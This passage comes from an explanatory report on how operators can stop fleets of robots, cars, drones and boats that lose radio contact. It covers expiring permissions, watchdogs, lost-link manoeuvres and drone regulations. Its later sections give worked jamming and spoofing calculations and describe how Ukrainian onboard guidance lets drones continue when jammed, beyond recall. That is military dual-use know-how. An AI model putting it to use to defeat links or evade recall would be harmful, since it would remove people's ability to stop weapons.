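A permission can instead state how long it lasts. The clocks then don't need to agree on the time, as long as they run at nearly the same rate. An ordinary quartz clock gains or loses a few seconds a day, or less than a millisecond over five seconds. But if the machine starts counting when the permission arrives, the operator has to add the longest possible delivery delay to W. A delay of 4 seconds, like the one on the 5G drive, would raise W from about 8 seconds to about 12. The machine can avoid this by requesting each renewal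 and counting from when it sends the request, since the central computer can't have granted the renewal before then.

A central computer may also have to wait after it restarts. Gray and Cheriton require a server that has crashed to honour the leases it granted before the crash. The easiest way is for the server to store the length of its longest lease and change nothing for that long after restarting. A fleet's central computer that had lost its records could likewise treat every machine as still moving until W had passed since the restart.

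Their reason for choosing longer leases, to reduce the server's work, also differed from a fleet operator's. With a 10-second term, lease traffic was a tenth of what it would have been if workstations had checked with the server every time, and longer terms reduced it little further. Renewals should rarely be a heavy load for a fleet. If 1,000 machines each renewed once a second, that would be 1,000 renewals a second, far below the 17,000 contacts a second that Ocado's system makes on one warehouse grid. Radio outages are a better reason to make permissions longer.

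The formula for W holds only if every machine obeys its own timer. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee also excludes components that behave arbitrarily. A robot whose driving software had crashed or been hijacked might ignore an expired permission, so it makes sense to put the timer in a separate component that can stop the motors by itself.

### Timeouts in real machines

Bu and colleagues did this with their rubbish bins. They set up a watchdog, a timer that shuts a machine down unless regular signals keep resetting it, on the board that controls the motors. The researchers' computers had to keep sending commands, even if only to stand still. After one second without a command, the board shut the motors down, whatever the last command had been. The researchers also had to hold down a button for a robot to move. Releasing the button couldn't have stopped a robot that was out of range, however,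 because the signal that it had been released also travelled by radio.

*Sharing the Load* (Krawciw, Antonyshyn and colleagues, 2025) describes a much shorter limit. Two 800-kilogram rovers carried a mock-up of a lunar habitat module between them, so the cargo or the rovers could be damaged if one stopped and the other kept going. Each rover regularly sent the other a timestamped signal, or heartbeat. Both made a soft stop, which is less drastic than an emergency stop, if 200 milliseconds passed without a heartbeat or if a heartbeat took longer than that to arrive. At their usual speed of half a metre per second, the rovers would travel 10 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. The sliding joint under the cargo allowed 50 centimetres of movement either way.

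Checking the delay catches a fault that a simple timer misses. If heartbeats arrive regularly but four seconds late, the timer keeps resetting, and the machine carries on for another four seconds after the sender has stopped. *Data-Driven Adaptive Resource Allocation for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026), which covers remote driving over rural 5G networks, similarly counts any packet that arrives more than 800 milliseconds after sending as lost, because a remote driver can't use it.

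The rovers stopped when they lost contact with each other, but not when they lost contact with people. On several runs the convoy lost its link to the ground station and kept driving until the link returned. Krawciw and colleagues had deliberately removed the ground station from the chain of communication, and they count these runs as successes. But during the gaps, nobody at the ground station could have used that link to stop the rovers. If a designer wants people to be able to stop a fleet by ceasing to transmit, the heartbeat signal has to come from those people.

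Krawciw and colleagues suggest varying the time limit with the situation. Rovers that share a load need a strict limit, but they are also close together, so they probably have a good link. Rovers driving separately have a worse link and more room for error.

In factories, the time limit also affects how much floor space a robot needs. The humanoid at Siemens worked behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone walks through it. The international standard ISO 13855 sets the curtain's distance from the hazard by multiplying the total stopping time by a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and then adding a margin. The robot's watchdog could take up to 192 milliseconds to detect a lost link, which adds about 31 centimetres to that distance. Ding and colleagues could keep the watchdog this short partly because the robot never left the range of one access point. The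 total stopping time was about 1.1 seconds at worst, mostly because the robot had to steady itself.

### Wireless emergency stops

A wireless emergency stop button usually combines a stop command with an expiring permission. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a 50-kilogram rescue robot with about €83 of parts. The handheld unit sends its state over three radio links. Bluetooth and ESP-NOW transmit 20 times a second, and LoRa, which has a longer range, transmits about 9 times a second. Pressing the button sends a stop command immediately. If the robot receives nothing over any of the three links for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors.

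Using three links reduces unwanted stops, since any one of them can keep the robot running. But Bluetooth and ESP-NOW share the 2.4-gigahertz radio band, so the same interference could block both. If only LoRa were left, two lost messages in a row would stop the robot.

Fabian and colleagues switched the button's state 1,000 times in each of five settings. With a clear line of sight at 12 metres, the signal took 8 milliseconds on average. Through a stone wall it took 33, and the slowest signal took 128. With LoRa alone the average was 249 milliseconds. They timed how quickly the button restored power to the motors, because leftover voltage would have blurred the timing of a power cut. The results therefore show how long the messages take, and the robot would need more time to stop.

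Stop buttons connected through a factory network have to allow for delays at more steps. In *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), a stop signal travelled over a factory radio system called IO-Link Wireless and a private 5G network to a controller, and then back to the robot. It took 66.8 milliseconds on average and 113.5 at most. The worst delays on each part of the route added up to 149.6 milliseconds. A watchdog with a shorter limit could stop the robot even when the network was working normally.

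When a worker carries an emergency stop button between work areas, the button has to switch from one radio cell to the next. If the machines stop whenever they lose the button's signal, even a short gap during the switch could halt them. In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024) built a portable button that keeps its safety function as it moves between cells, and their experiments showed that the handover worked.

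### Permissions that already contain the ending

A central computer can also approve a whole plan that finishes safely, so that a robot needs no further instructions if it loses contact. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for small drones that explore an area and share one charging station mounted on a rover. About once a second, each drone proposes a path that continues its search for two seconds and then flies to the charger. The central computer accepts the new path or tells the drone to keep to its old one, which also ends at the charger.

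If no answer arrives by the deadline, each drone follows its last approved path back. The central computer has already sent the drones the sequence in which to return, based on how much flying time each has left, so that no two arrive together. The rover stops and waits for them. Naveed and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every drone gets back with enough charge.

This adds a lot to the waiting time. The experiments allowed 15 seconds between arrivals, so the fourth of four drones would hover for a minute before starting its return. An operator who switched off the central computer would have to include all of that hovering time in b in the formula for W.

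Some permissions need no renewals. In *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking*, Tan, Wang and colleagues apply leases to laser surgery on a patient's windpipe. The ventilator has to stop supplying oxygen before the laser comes on, or the windpipe could catch fire, but it can't stay off for long, or the patient could suffocate. Each device starts a timer when it enters its risky state, which is off for the ventilator and on for the laser. It leaves that state when the timer runs out, even if no order to do so has arrived. The ventilator's timer has to outlast the laser's by a safe margin so that the oxygen never returns while the laser is on.

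Tan and colleagues prove that, with suitable timer settings, the devices keep to these rules however many radio messages get lost. They compared their design with one that relies on regular polling, and both were safe. The timers interfered less with the work when the radio link was good or moderately bad, but polling did better when it was very bad.

The same method would suit a robot with a short, predictable job. Before take-off, an operator could give a drone permission to fly for 20 minutes, with no way to extend it. This would guarantee that the flight ended even if the drone's radio never worked, but the operator might have to wait the full 20 minutes for it to end.

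### Passing stops and permissions between machines

When an operator can't reach every machine in a swarm, the machines that receive a stop command can repeat it to their neighbours. Suppose each of the ten machines that missed the command in the earlier example has four neighbours in range that received it, and each repeat has a 90% chance of getting through. A given machine then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing all four repeats, and the chance that any of the ten keeps moving is about 1 in 1,000.

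Relaying the command works less well when machines lose contact as a group. If ten drones are together behind a hill, there may be no machine nearby that received the command and can pass it on. Relaying also requires machines to keep their radios on after they stop, so an emergency stop that cuts all power would prevent it.

The rover convoy used a simple form of relaying, in which a soft stop or an emergency stop on either rover caused a soft stop on the other. This is sensible for two rovers joined by their cargo, but in a larger fleet it would also spread unwanted stops. If 1,000 machines each had one unwanted stop every 1,000 hours and each stop spread to all the others, the whole fleet would halt about once an hour.

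Relaying permissions is riskier than relaying stop commands. A stop command that arrives twice, or ten minutes late, causes at worst an unwanted stop, but an old permission can keep a machine running after the operator has tried to stop it. Suppose two drones treat every renewal as valid for five seconds from its arrival, and each passes on whatever it receives. If the central computer went silent, they could keep renewing each other's permission until their batteries ran out. Even in a line of drones that passed renewals in only one direction, each drone could add almost five seconds, so the last of 40 might still be flying more than three minutes after the central computer went silent.

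A permission with a fixed expiry time prevents this. Every copy expires at the same moment, however many drones have passed it on, and the waiting time W doesn't change.

The permission also has to show who issued it, in a form the machines can check and others can't easily forge. Otherwise a drone might accept a renewal that its neighbour made up. A swarm that replaces its own leader, like the one Dorigo's group designed, could also avoid a shutdown if the new leader were able to issue permissions.

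Stop commands also need a timestamp, because a machine might receive a stop command and, a moment later, a relayed permission that the central computer issued before the stop. The stop should cancel every permission with an earlier timestamp, and the machine should stay stopped until a person releases it. The Siemens robot could not move again until an operator acknowledged the stop on a control panel, and Bu and colleagues had to clear the watchdog's lock before a bin would drive.

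Computer scientists have also designed leases to withstand attackers. *T-Lease* (2021) requires that, even during an attack, the issuer's records show a lease for every holder whose lease has not expired. Its guarantee that holders can obtain leases applies only when nobody is attacking. A fleet that relied on such leases would have the same bias toward stopping. An attacker could make its machines stop but could not keep them running after their permissions had expired.

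## What a machine does when it loses contact

A timer can detect that a machine has lost contact, but a designer still has to choose what the machine does next, which engineers call its lost-link behaviour. The simplest choice is to cut the power, which works if the machine is stable without power and in nobody's way. Few machines outside a warehouse meet both conditions.

| Machine | If it loses power while moving | Usual lost-link behaviour |
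|---|---|---|
| Wheeled warehouse robot | Brakes and stands still | Stop in place |
| Car in a fast lane | Slows down and blocks the lane | Pull over, or brake in the lane |
| Multicopter | Falls | Hover, land or fly home |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Glides, if its controls still work | Circle, then fly a planned route |
| Boat | Floats and drifts | Hold position or return |
| Walking robot | Collapses | Stand still, then kneel or sit |

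### A robot that only needs brakes

Many wheeled robots have brakes that springs close and electricity holds open, so a loss of power applies them. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared stops in one second, after 75 centimetres. (The figures in this and the other worked examples below are illustrative.) To stop when it loses contact, the robot needs only a timer and its brakes, and it doesn't need to know where it is.

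The robot stops wherever it happens to be, which can be a bad place, such as in front of a fire door. If it has pinned someone against a shelf, locked brakes will hold it there, so people nearby need a way to release the brakes by hand. A robot with a tall load may also tip over if it brakes too hard, so it should slow down under power first.

### Getting a car out of its lane

A car is just as stable without power, but if it stops in its lane, the cars behind may hit it. Suppose a driverless car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) loses contact and brakes gently in its lane. It stops after 10 seconds and 150 metres. Another driver then comes round a bend at the same speed and sees it from 100 metres away. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the second car needs 120 metres to stop and would hit the first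 at about 56 kilometres per hour.

A car that can only brake in its lane when it loses contact is easy to stop, but it becomes a hazard once it has stopped. A better response is to drive somewhere safer first, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the car needs 10 seconds to find gaps in the traffic, 12 seconds to change lanes twice and 10 seconds to brake on the hard shoulder, it drives itself for another 32 seconds and covers about 800 metres.

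The car has to do all of this driving itself, since nobody can help it once it has lost its link. It needs sensors that cover the neighbouring lanes, a map or camera view that shows where the shoulder is, and steering and brakes that work throughout. The manoeuvre can fail if the fault that triggered it also affects one of these. A car with broken rear sensors, for example, might be safer braking in its lane with its hazard lights on than moving across traffic it can't detect. Designers can therefore rank the manoeuvres and have the car use the best one that its remaining equipment allows.

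A car that loses only its radio link should be able to pull over properly, because losing the link doesn't damage the equipment it needs to do so. The car could also finish its trip, which would cause less disruption, but then an operator could not stop it by no longer renewing its permission.

### China's rule for driverless cars

From 1 July 2027, China will require automated cars to get out of the way before they stop. The rule is part of GB 44721-2026, the country's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which covers two levels of automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car handles everything itself under the conditions it was designed for.

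Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, explained the difference in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua (Tang, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). The manoeuvre should stop a Level 3 car at the roadside and a Level 4 car in a safe area. Neither car may obstruct traffic. Sun called the Level 4 requirement stricter, presumably because the edge of a busy road can be clear of traffic and still be a poor place to leave passengers.

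Sun described these as the aims of the manoeuvre, and no rule can guarantee that a car with broken steering will reach the roadside.

A Level 3 car relies first on its driver. The system has to check that the driver is in the seat and belted, and use at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, to judge whether they are fit to take over. Each judgement may take up to 30 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed can travel 900 metres. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car has to move out of traffic and stop by itself, according to Caixin's account of the February 2026 draft, *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

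For a Level 4 car, the person who might fail to respond is the remote assistant. The draft that China's industry ministry opened for comment in June 2026 required such cars to manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the draft says that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must respond reasonably and may not leave the problem to the assistant. The article contrasts this with the stoppage in Wuhan that March, when Baidu's driverless taxis lost their cloud connection and stopped where they were. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode.

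It seems right to let a car ask a person for advice in a confusing situation, as Waymo's cars do. But its safe stop can't depend on the answer, since the car may be stopping because it has lost the link.

New models have to comply with the rule from July 2027, and the June draft gave already approved models until 1 August 2028. The ministry's assessment of a new model covers its minimal risk manoeuvre, so a manufacturer will have to demonstrate the manoeuvre before selling the car.

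A car that has stopped safely still needs someone to collect it. Shanghai's rules for test vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require the operator to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). If the car were blocking a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, 250 vehicles would come up behind it in that time.

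### Multicopters and the flight home

A multicopter, a drone held up by several rotors, falls if it loses power. Without air resistance, a fall from 100 metres would take about 4.5 seconds, and the drone would hit the ground at about 44 metres per second. The autopilot therefore has to keep flying the drone after it loses contact, and it usually has three options.

A drone that loses its link can hover, which gives the link a chance to return but drains the battery. It can also land on the spot, which ends the flight quickly, although the spot may be a road or a lake. The third option is return-to-home. The autopilot records the drone's position before take-off, and if the drone later loses the link, it climbs to a set height, flies straight back, descends and switches off its motors. To do this, it must keep its balance, measure its height and work out its position, normally by satellite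 navigation.

Each step of a drone's return home can go wrong. A crane may be taller than the set return height. The home position may be out of date if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved. Jamming can block satellite navigation along with the radio link, leaving the drone unable to find home. To help avoid obstacles, the ArduPilot autopilot can have the drone retrace its outward path, which was clear when it flew out.

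Wind is a less obvious problem. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second needs 200 seconds to cover 3 kilometres in still air, but 600 seconds against a headwind of 10 metres per second. To be sure of getting back, it should turn round as soon as

remaining flying time ≤ d / (v − w) + r

where d is the distance home, v is the drone's speed through the air, w is the headwind and r is a reserve. With a reserve of two minutes, this drone has to turn back with 12 minutes of flying time left, compared with just over 5 in still air. If it waits for the link to fail and only then considers its battery, it may already be too late.

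Return-to-home also works less well for a fleet than for a single drone. If 100 drones lose the same link and fly straight to the same landing pad, their paths cross near the end. Landing them one at a time, 15 seconds apart, would take 25 minutes, and the last drones might run out of power before their turn. An operator can prevent much of this before take-off by giving the drones different return heights and several places to land.

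### Fixed-wing aircraft and planned routes

A fixed-wing drone can't hover, because its wings produce lift only while it moves forward. If its engine stops at a height of 120 metres, a drone that glides 10 metres for every metre of height it loses can travel 1.2 kilometres. But it can steer to a landing place only if its control surfaces and autopilot still have power, so cutting all power removes control over where it lands.

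An aircraft that can't hover loiters instead, circling a fixed point while its radio tries to reconnect. If the link stays down, the aircraft follows a lost-link route, a series of points that its crew stored onboard earlier. The route usually ends at an airfield and may also include a place to crash without hurting anyone if the aircraft can't get that far.

Planning the route in advance makes the aircraft predictable to other people. In the United States, a drone that has lost its link can broadcast the transponder code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know the link is lost. If they also have its route, they can keep other aircraft away from it. But the crew has to keep the route up to date during the flight, because one that was safe at take-off may later lead through a thunderstorm or leave too little fuel.

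A stored route is also useless if the software doesn't follow it. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight from southern Maryland. The helicopter was supposed to return to base by itself, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, The New York Times reported that month. Its operators regained control from another ground station and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software problem.

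The Fire Scout had lost-link instructions, but its ordinary flight software failed to carry them out. People could recover the aircraft only because another radio link worked. Lost-link software is hard to trust partly because it seldom runs. A drone may make hundreds of flights with a good link before it first needs that software.

### Systems that end a flight

An independent flight termination system covers this kind of failure. It has its own receiver, battery and means of bringing the aircraft down, and shares as little as possible with the autopilot. Depending on the aircraft, it may shut off the engine, release a parachute or force the control surfaces into a position that ends the flight.

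Some termination systems act on a command from the ground. Others act when a continuous signal from the ground stops, so a jammer could bring down an aircraft that was flying normally.

Termination also moves the danger from the air to the ground. A drone descending by parachute at 5 metres per second takes 24 seconds to fall 120 metres, and a wind of 10 metres per second would carry it 240 metres in that time. This may be acceptable over empty land at a test range, but over a suburb it would often be safer to let a working autopilot fly the drone home, and to terminate the flight only if the drone is leaving its planned area.

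### Rules for drones flown beyond sight

The European Union's Regulation 2019/945 requires most classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable method for either regaining a lost link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the risk to other people. Class C6 is for flights beyond the pilot's sight under a standard set of conditions, which include keeping people out of the area below. A C6 drone must also give the pilot a way to end the flight that is independent of its automatic flight control, forces the drone down and prevents it from flying on under power. For most other flights beyond sight, the operator must assess the risks and get an authorisation.

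The independent device in the European rule still depends on a stop command, since the pilot has to trigger it. If it used the same radio link as the rest of the drone, it would fail when that link did. The lost-link behaviour would then have to end the flight, so the drone would still rely on its autopilot.

The United States mostly decides case by case. Its existing rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver, as it did for Zipline. The pilot must also make sure the drone won't pose an undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. The rules don't specify a method, so one operator can choose return-to-home and another an immediate landing.

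The FAA published Part 108, its proposed general rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, on 7 August 2025, almost a year after the deadline in a 2024 law. The same law gives it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December.

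The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. The agency reopened public comments on this in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance. Lost-link behaviour matters here because a pilot who has to avoid a drone depends on it flying predictably, even when its operator can't control it.

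### Boats that drift

Cutting a boat's engine when it loses contact can be dangerous because the boat stays afloat but drifts with the water. If a current of 1 metre per second carries it towards a breakwater 300 metres away, it will hit the breakwater in five minutes. A boat without power also tends to turn side-on to the waves, which makes a small one easier to capsize.

The usual alternatives are to hold position under power, return to an agreed meeting point or continue with the task. To hold position, the boat has to measure its drift and keep correcting for it, which uses fuel. A fixed position may be dangerous if it lies in a shipping lane, since a large ship can take more than a kilometre to stop. The boat therefore needs to detect other vessels and follow the international rules on giving way while it waits.

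Maritime collision rules have a category for a vessel that can't manoeuvre. At night it shows two red lights, one above the other, so that others keep clear. An unmanned boat could switch on these lights automatically when its engine stops, which would at least warn nearby crews. The lights need electricity, though, so a system that cut all power would turn them off too.

### Robots that fall when switched off

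A humanoid robot stands upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls when they lose power. If its centre of mass were 90 centimetres above the floor and its legs stayed rigid, a tilt of 1 degree would grow to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds, though the unpowered knees would probably fold sooner. If its centre of mass dropped by 75 centimetres, the fall would release as much energy as the robot would have when moving at 3.8 metres per second.

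A walking robot that loses contact should keep its balance, as the humanoid in the Siemens tests did, and then kneel or sit before it switches off. Otherwise it could fall on the person standing next to it, who may be the one who pressed the emergency stop. The robot needs working balance control throughout and enough battery for the movement. A four-legged robot has an easier task because its body is lower and it can lie down.

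Standing still works badly if the robot is on stairs or on one leg when it loses the signal. It also doesn't help if the balance software is faulty. The robot will then fall, and the designer can only limit the harm, for example by keeping people at least a body length away.

A balanced standstill also conflicts with ordinary factory practice. It resembles a category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered and so doesn't normally count as an emergency stop. Kneeling before cutting the power would fit category 1, but the motors would have to stay on for several more seconds, and someone caught in the robot's arms might not be able to wait that long.

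The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is addressing robots of this kind in ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which includes robots that balance on wheels as well as those that walk. In 2025 it was a working draft, so experts could still change its basic requirements. Older standards for industrial robots were mostly written for machines that stay upright when the power goes off, so they give designers little guidance on when a humanoid may fall.

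### How long a machine must run itself

All of these machines except the warehouse robot have to keep controlling themselves for a while to stop safely. The table gives illustrative times.

| Machine | Safe stop | Time without help |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Brake | 1 second |
| Walking robot | Steady itself, kneel and switch off | 4 seconds |
| Car | Move from the fast lane to the shoulder | 32 seconds |
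| Multicopter | Fly 3 km home against the wind | 10 minutes |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Fly 50 km home at 25 m/s | 33 minutes |
| Boat | Sail 20 km home at 2.5 m/s | 2.2 hours |

Leaving out onboard autonomy therefore wouldn't make most fleets safer to stop. Without it, a car would halt in front of other traffic and a drone would fall. But the autonomy that lets a machine stop safely also lets it keep operating. Software that can take a car from the fast lane to the shoulder without help could also drive it across the city.

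These times also lengthen how long the operator must wait after last renewing an expiring permission. In the earlier formula, W = L + ε + b, the stopping time b was 3 seconds for cars braking from city speed. For the boats in the table, b would be more than two hours, and the operator would have to assume during that time that they were still under way.

A second, cruder stop can put a limit on the wait. The machine first gets a fixed time D to finish its preferred manoeuvre. If it is still moving after that, a separate component stops it by the simplest available means, which takes a further time c:

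W = L + ε + D + c

If a permission lasts 5 seconds, the clock allowance is 0.1 seconds, the car has a minute to pull over, and a separate controller then takes 10 seconds to brake it in its lane, every car would stop within about 75 seconds. This holds even if the driving software ignores the order to stop. For the second stop, a drone might use a parachute, and a boat might cut its engine and drift.

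D has to be long enough for a working machine to finish, or the cruder stop will interrupt cars that are about to reach the shoulder. But a faulty machine can keep going for just as long. At 30 metres per second, a car that did not follow the order could travel 1.8 kilometres before the separate controller began to brake.

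## Jamming and the move of decisions onto the drone

A civilian drone that loses its link can fly home, and at worst its operator has to repeat the flight. In a war, the enemy jams the link on purpose. A drone that turned back whenever it lost its link would never reach a well-defended target, so armies have moved more decisions onto the drone. This makes jamming less useful, but it also makes it harder for the drone's own side to stop it.

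### How jamming and spoofing work

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a receiver is using. It succeeds when the noise is strong enough compared with the signal, and in open air the ratio of the two is

J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₛ) × (dₛ / dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from the drone. Suppose a drone flies towards a target 10 kilometres away. The operator transmits with 1 watt, and a jammer beside the target transmits with 10. (The figures in this and the other worked examples below are illustrative.) Halfway there, the noise is 10 times as strong as the signal. One kilometre from the target, it is 810 times as strong. Jamming therefore tends to cut pilots off near the target, where steering matters most.

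The control link carries commands to the drone, so a jammer has to drown out the drone's receiver. If it succeeds, the pilot may still see the drone's video but can't steer it or call it off. The video link carries images back to the pilot, so a jammer has to reach the pilot's receiver, which is often further from the front. But video is harder to protect because it needs far more data than steering commands do. A pilot who loses only the video can't see where the drone is going but can still order it to abort.

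Satellite navigation is easier to jam than either link, because its signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are extremely faint on arrival. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a 1-watt jammer 10 kilometres away can be more than 10,000 times as strong. When satellite navigation is jammed, a pilot with a working radio link can still steer by video, but a drone flying by itself may get lost.

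Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. If a jammer blocks satellite navigation, the drone can usually detect that it has no position, then switch to another method or end its flight. A spoofed drone still receives a position, but it is wrong. If a spoofer shifts the reported position 2 metres further east every second, the autopilot steers west to compensate, and after five minutes the drone is 600 metres off course.

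*How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, mentions a Ukrainian sea drone that was thrown off course by electronic warfare, leading to an explosion in a Romanian port. Electronic warfare includes jamming and spoofing, and either could have sent the drone off course.

### What each countermeasure does to recall

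| Response to jamming | How it helps | Can the operator still call the drone off? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing frequency | Makes the jammer spread its power | Yes, until the noise gets too strong |
| Relay | Brings a stronger signal to the drone | Yes, while the relay works |
| Fibre-optic cable | Replaces the radio link | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Onboard guidance | Lets the drone finish without a link | Only if a link survives |

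If the transmitter and receiver hop between 100 channels in an order that the jammer can't predict, the jammer has to spread its power across all of them, and only a hundredth of it lands on the channel in use. If the link works as long as the noise is no stronger than the signal, hopping would let the drone in the example get within 2.4 kilometres of the target before losing its link, instead of 7.6.

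A relay, such as a second drone that repeats the operator's signal, can get closer to the first drone than the operator can. If it transmitted with the same power and followed 2 kilometres behind, the hopping link would hold until the first drone was 630 metres from the target. An order to abort gets through for as long as steering commands do, so both methods help the operator recall the drone as well as steer it. But if the relay fails, every drone that depends on it may lose contact at once.

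A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio noise doesn't affect them. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine guides some one-way attack drones this way. Of the four responses, this one is best for human control, because it defeats jamming without removing the pilot. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

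With onboard guidance, the pilot picks a target on the video feed, and software on the drone then tracks it and steers towards it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian software could recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away on average in combat, and from up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

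In the worked example, a pilot with hopping and a relay could lock on at 1 kilometre. With the drone flying at 25 metres per second, the pilot would have about 15 seconds to recall it before the link failed, and could not recall it during the last 25 seconds of flight. A pilot with hopping alone would lose contact before the drone was close enough to lock on.

### The Ukrainian evidence

CSIS reports that drones engaged their targets about 10 to 20% of the time under manual control, and about 70 to 80% of the time with autonomous navigation. At 15%, an army needs between six and seven drones on average for each success, compared with between one and two at 75%. This roughly fits CSIS's separate estimate that the number of drones per target fell from eight or nine to one or two.

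These rates come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Manufacturers have a reason to praise their products, and the drones with better software may have had easier targets. Success was also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on a specific point. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits only the top of the manual range. With a manual rate of 10%, the improvement would be seven or eight times. The study is therefore better evidence that success rates improved than of how much they improved.

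Jamming probably explains only part of the gain. Autonomous navigation also helps tired or inexperienced pilots, and soldiers can learn to use drones with such features in half an hour to a day. An army would therefore have reason to want this software even without jamming.

Onboard guidance then spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, or about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that short-range explosive drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025. Fixed-wing drones that can strike up to about 150 miles from the front followed in 2026 and began sustained attacks on Russian supply convoys that spring. Ukraine makes millions of the short-range drones and tens of thousands of the longer-range ones a year. The share that carries the software is unclear,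 but the software was plainly in everyday use by July 2026.

This software mostly steers a drone to a target that a person has chosen. Horowitz and colleagues describe Ukraine's TFL-1, which can continue alone if its data link fails after a person has picked the target. CSIS found in 2025 that people still made the decisions to attack, and that Ukrainian swarms existed only as small experiments.

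### How SpaceX cut off Russian terminals

The company that provides a link can also cut it. Russian units had been using Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, because it was widely available, reliable and easy to use. On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off terminals that were not registered in Ukraine, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, an analysis by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw.

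Only terminals on an approved list stay connected, so SpaceX didn't have to identify each Russian terminal. The list also risks cutting off friendly users who fail to register. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said this caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had registered in time.

For several days, Russian forces had to rely mainly on traditional communications, and some sources told OSW that this limited their activity. The cutoff also disrupted their drones' navigation. But on 9 February, four days after the date OSW gives for the cutoff, Beskrestnov announced that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites. To guide their drones, Russian forces also made more use of mesh networks, in which radios pass messages to one another.

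OSW describes these effects but does not count lost drones or cancelled attacks. Ukraine attacked in eastern Zaporizhzhia on 8 and 9 February, and Horowitz and colleagues report that it retook 78 square miles in five days that month. They credit the gain largely to Ukraine's growing use of drones. The cutoff may have helped too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the drones.

SpaceX could cut a link that the Russian drones depended on, even though it did not steer them. An army in that position can look for another link or build drones that need none. Russia responded first by finding other links, so the case is better evidence that armies have a reason to build drones that need no link than that any army has done so. Ukraine has the same reason, because SpaceX could cut off its terminals too. An accidental outage can have a similar effect, as when one stranded some of the US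 Navy's unmanned boats.

### Autonomy that defeats recall

An operator steers and stops a drone over the same link, and a jammer blocks both kinds of command. Onboard guidance lets the drone continue its mission when jammed, but the operator can't recall it while the link is down. Deliberately ending transmission won't stop the drone either, because it can't distinguish that from jamming.

How much this matters depends largely on how long the drone flies after a person last controlled it. A drone that loses its link 25 seconds before impact is not very different from an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either. But a drone that lost its link at the start of a 240-kilometre flight, at 30 metres per second, would be beyond recall for more than two hours. If its target were a military truck, the crew could surrender or park beside a school in that time.

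Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who learned this after the link to the drone had failed could not cancel the attack.

The debate about autonomous weapons is mostly about whether a person or a machine chooses the target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A weapon that only navigates by itself or locks on to a target chosen beforehand doesn't meet that definition. Many of Ukraine's new drones therefore seem to fall outside it, even though nobody can call them off while the enemy is jamming them.

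### The military case and the objections to it

Supporters of autonomy can point to Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian military's central aim for the future battlefield is to remove soldiers from direct combat. If the estimates of drones per target are roughly right, an army that gave up onboard guidance would need several times as many drones to hit the same number of targets. Guidance could also spare some bystanders, since a drone without it may crash anywhere once jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

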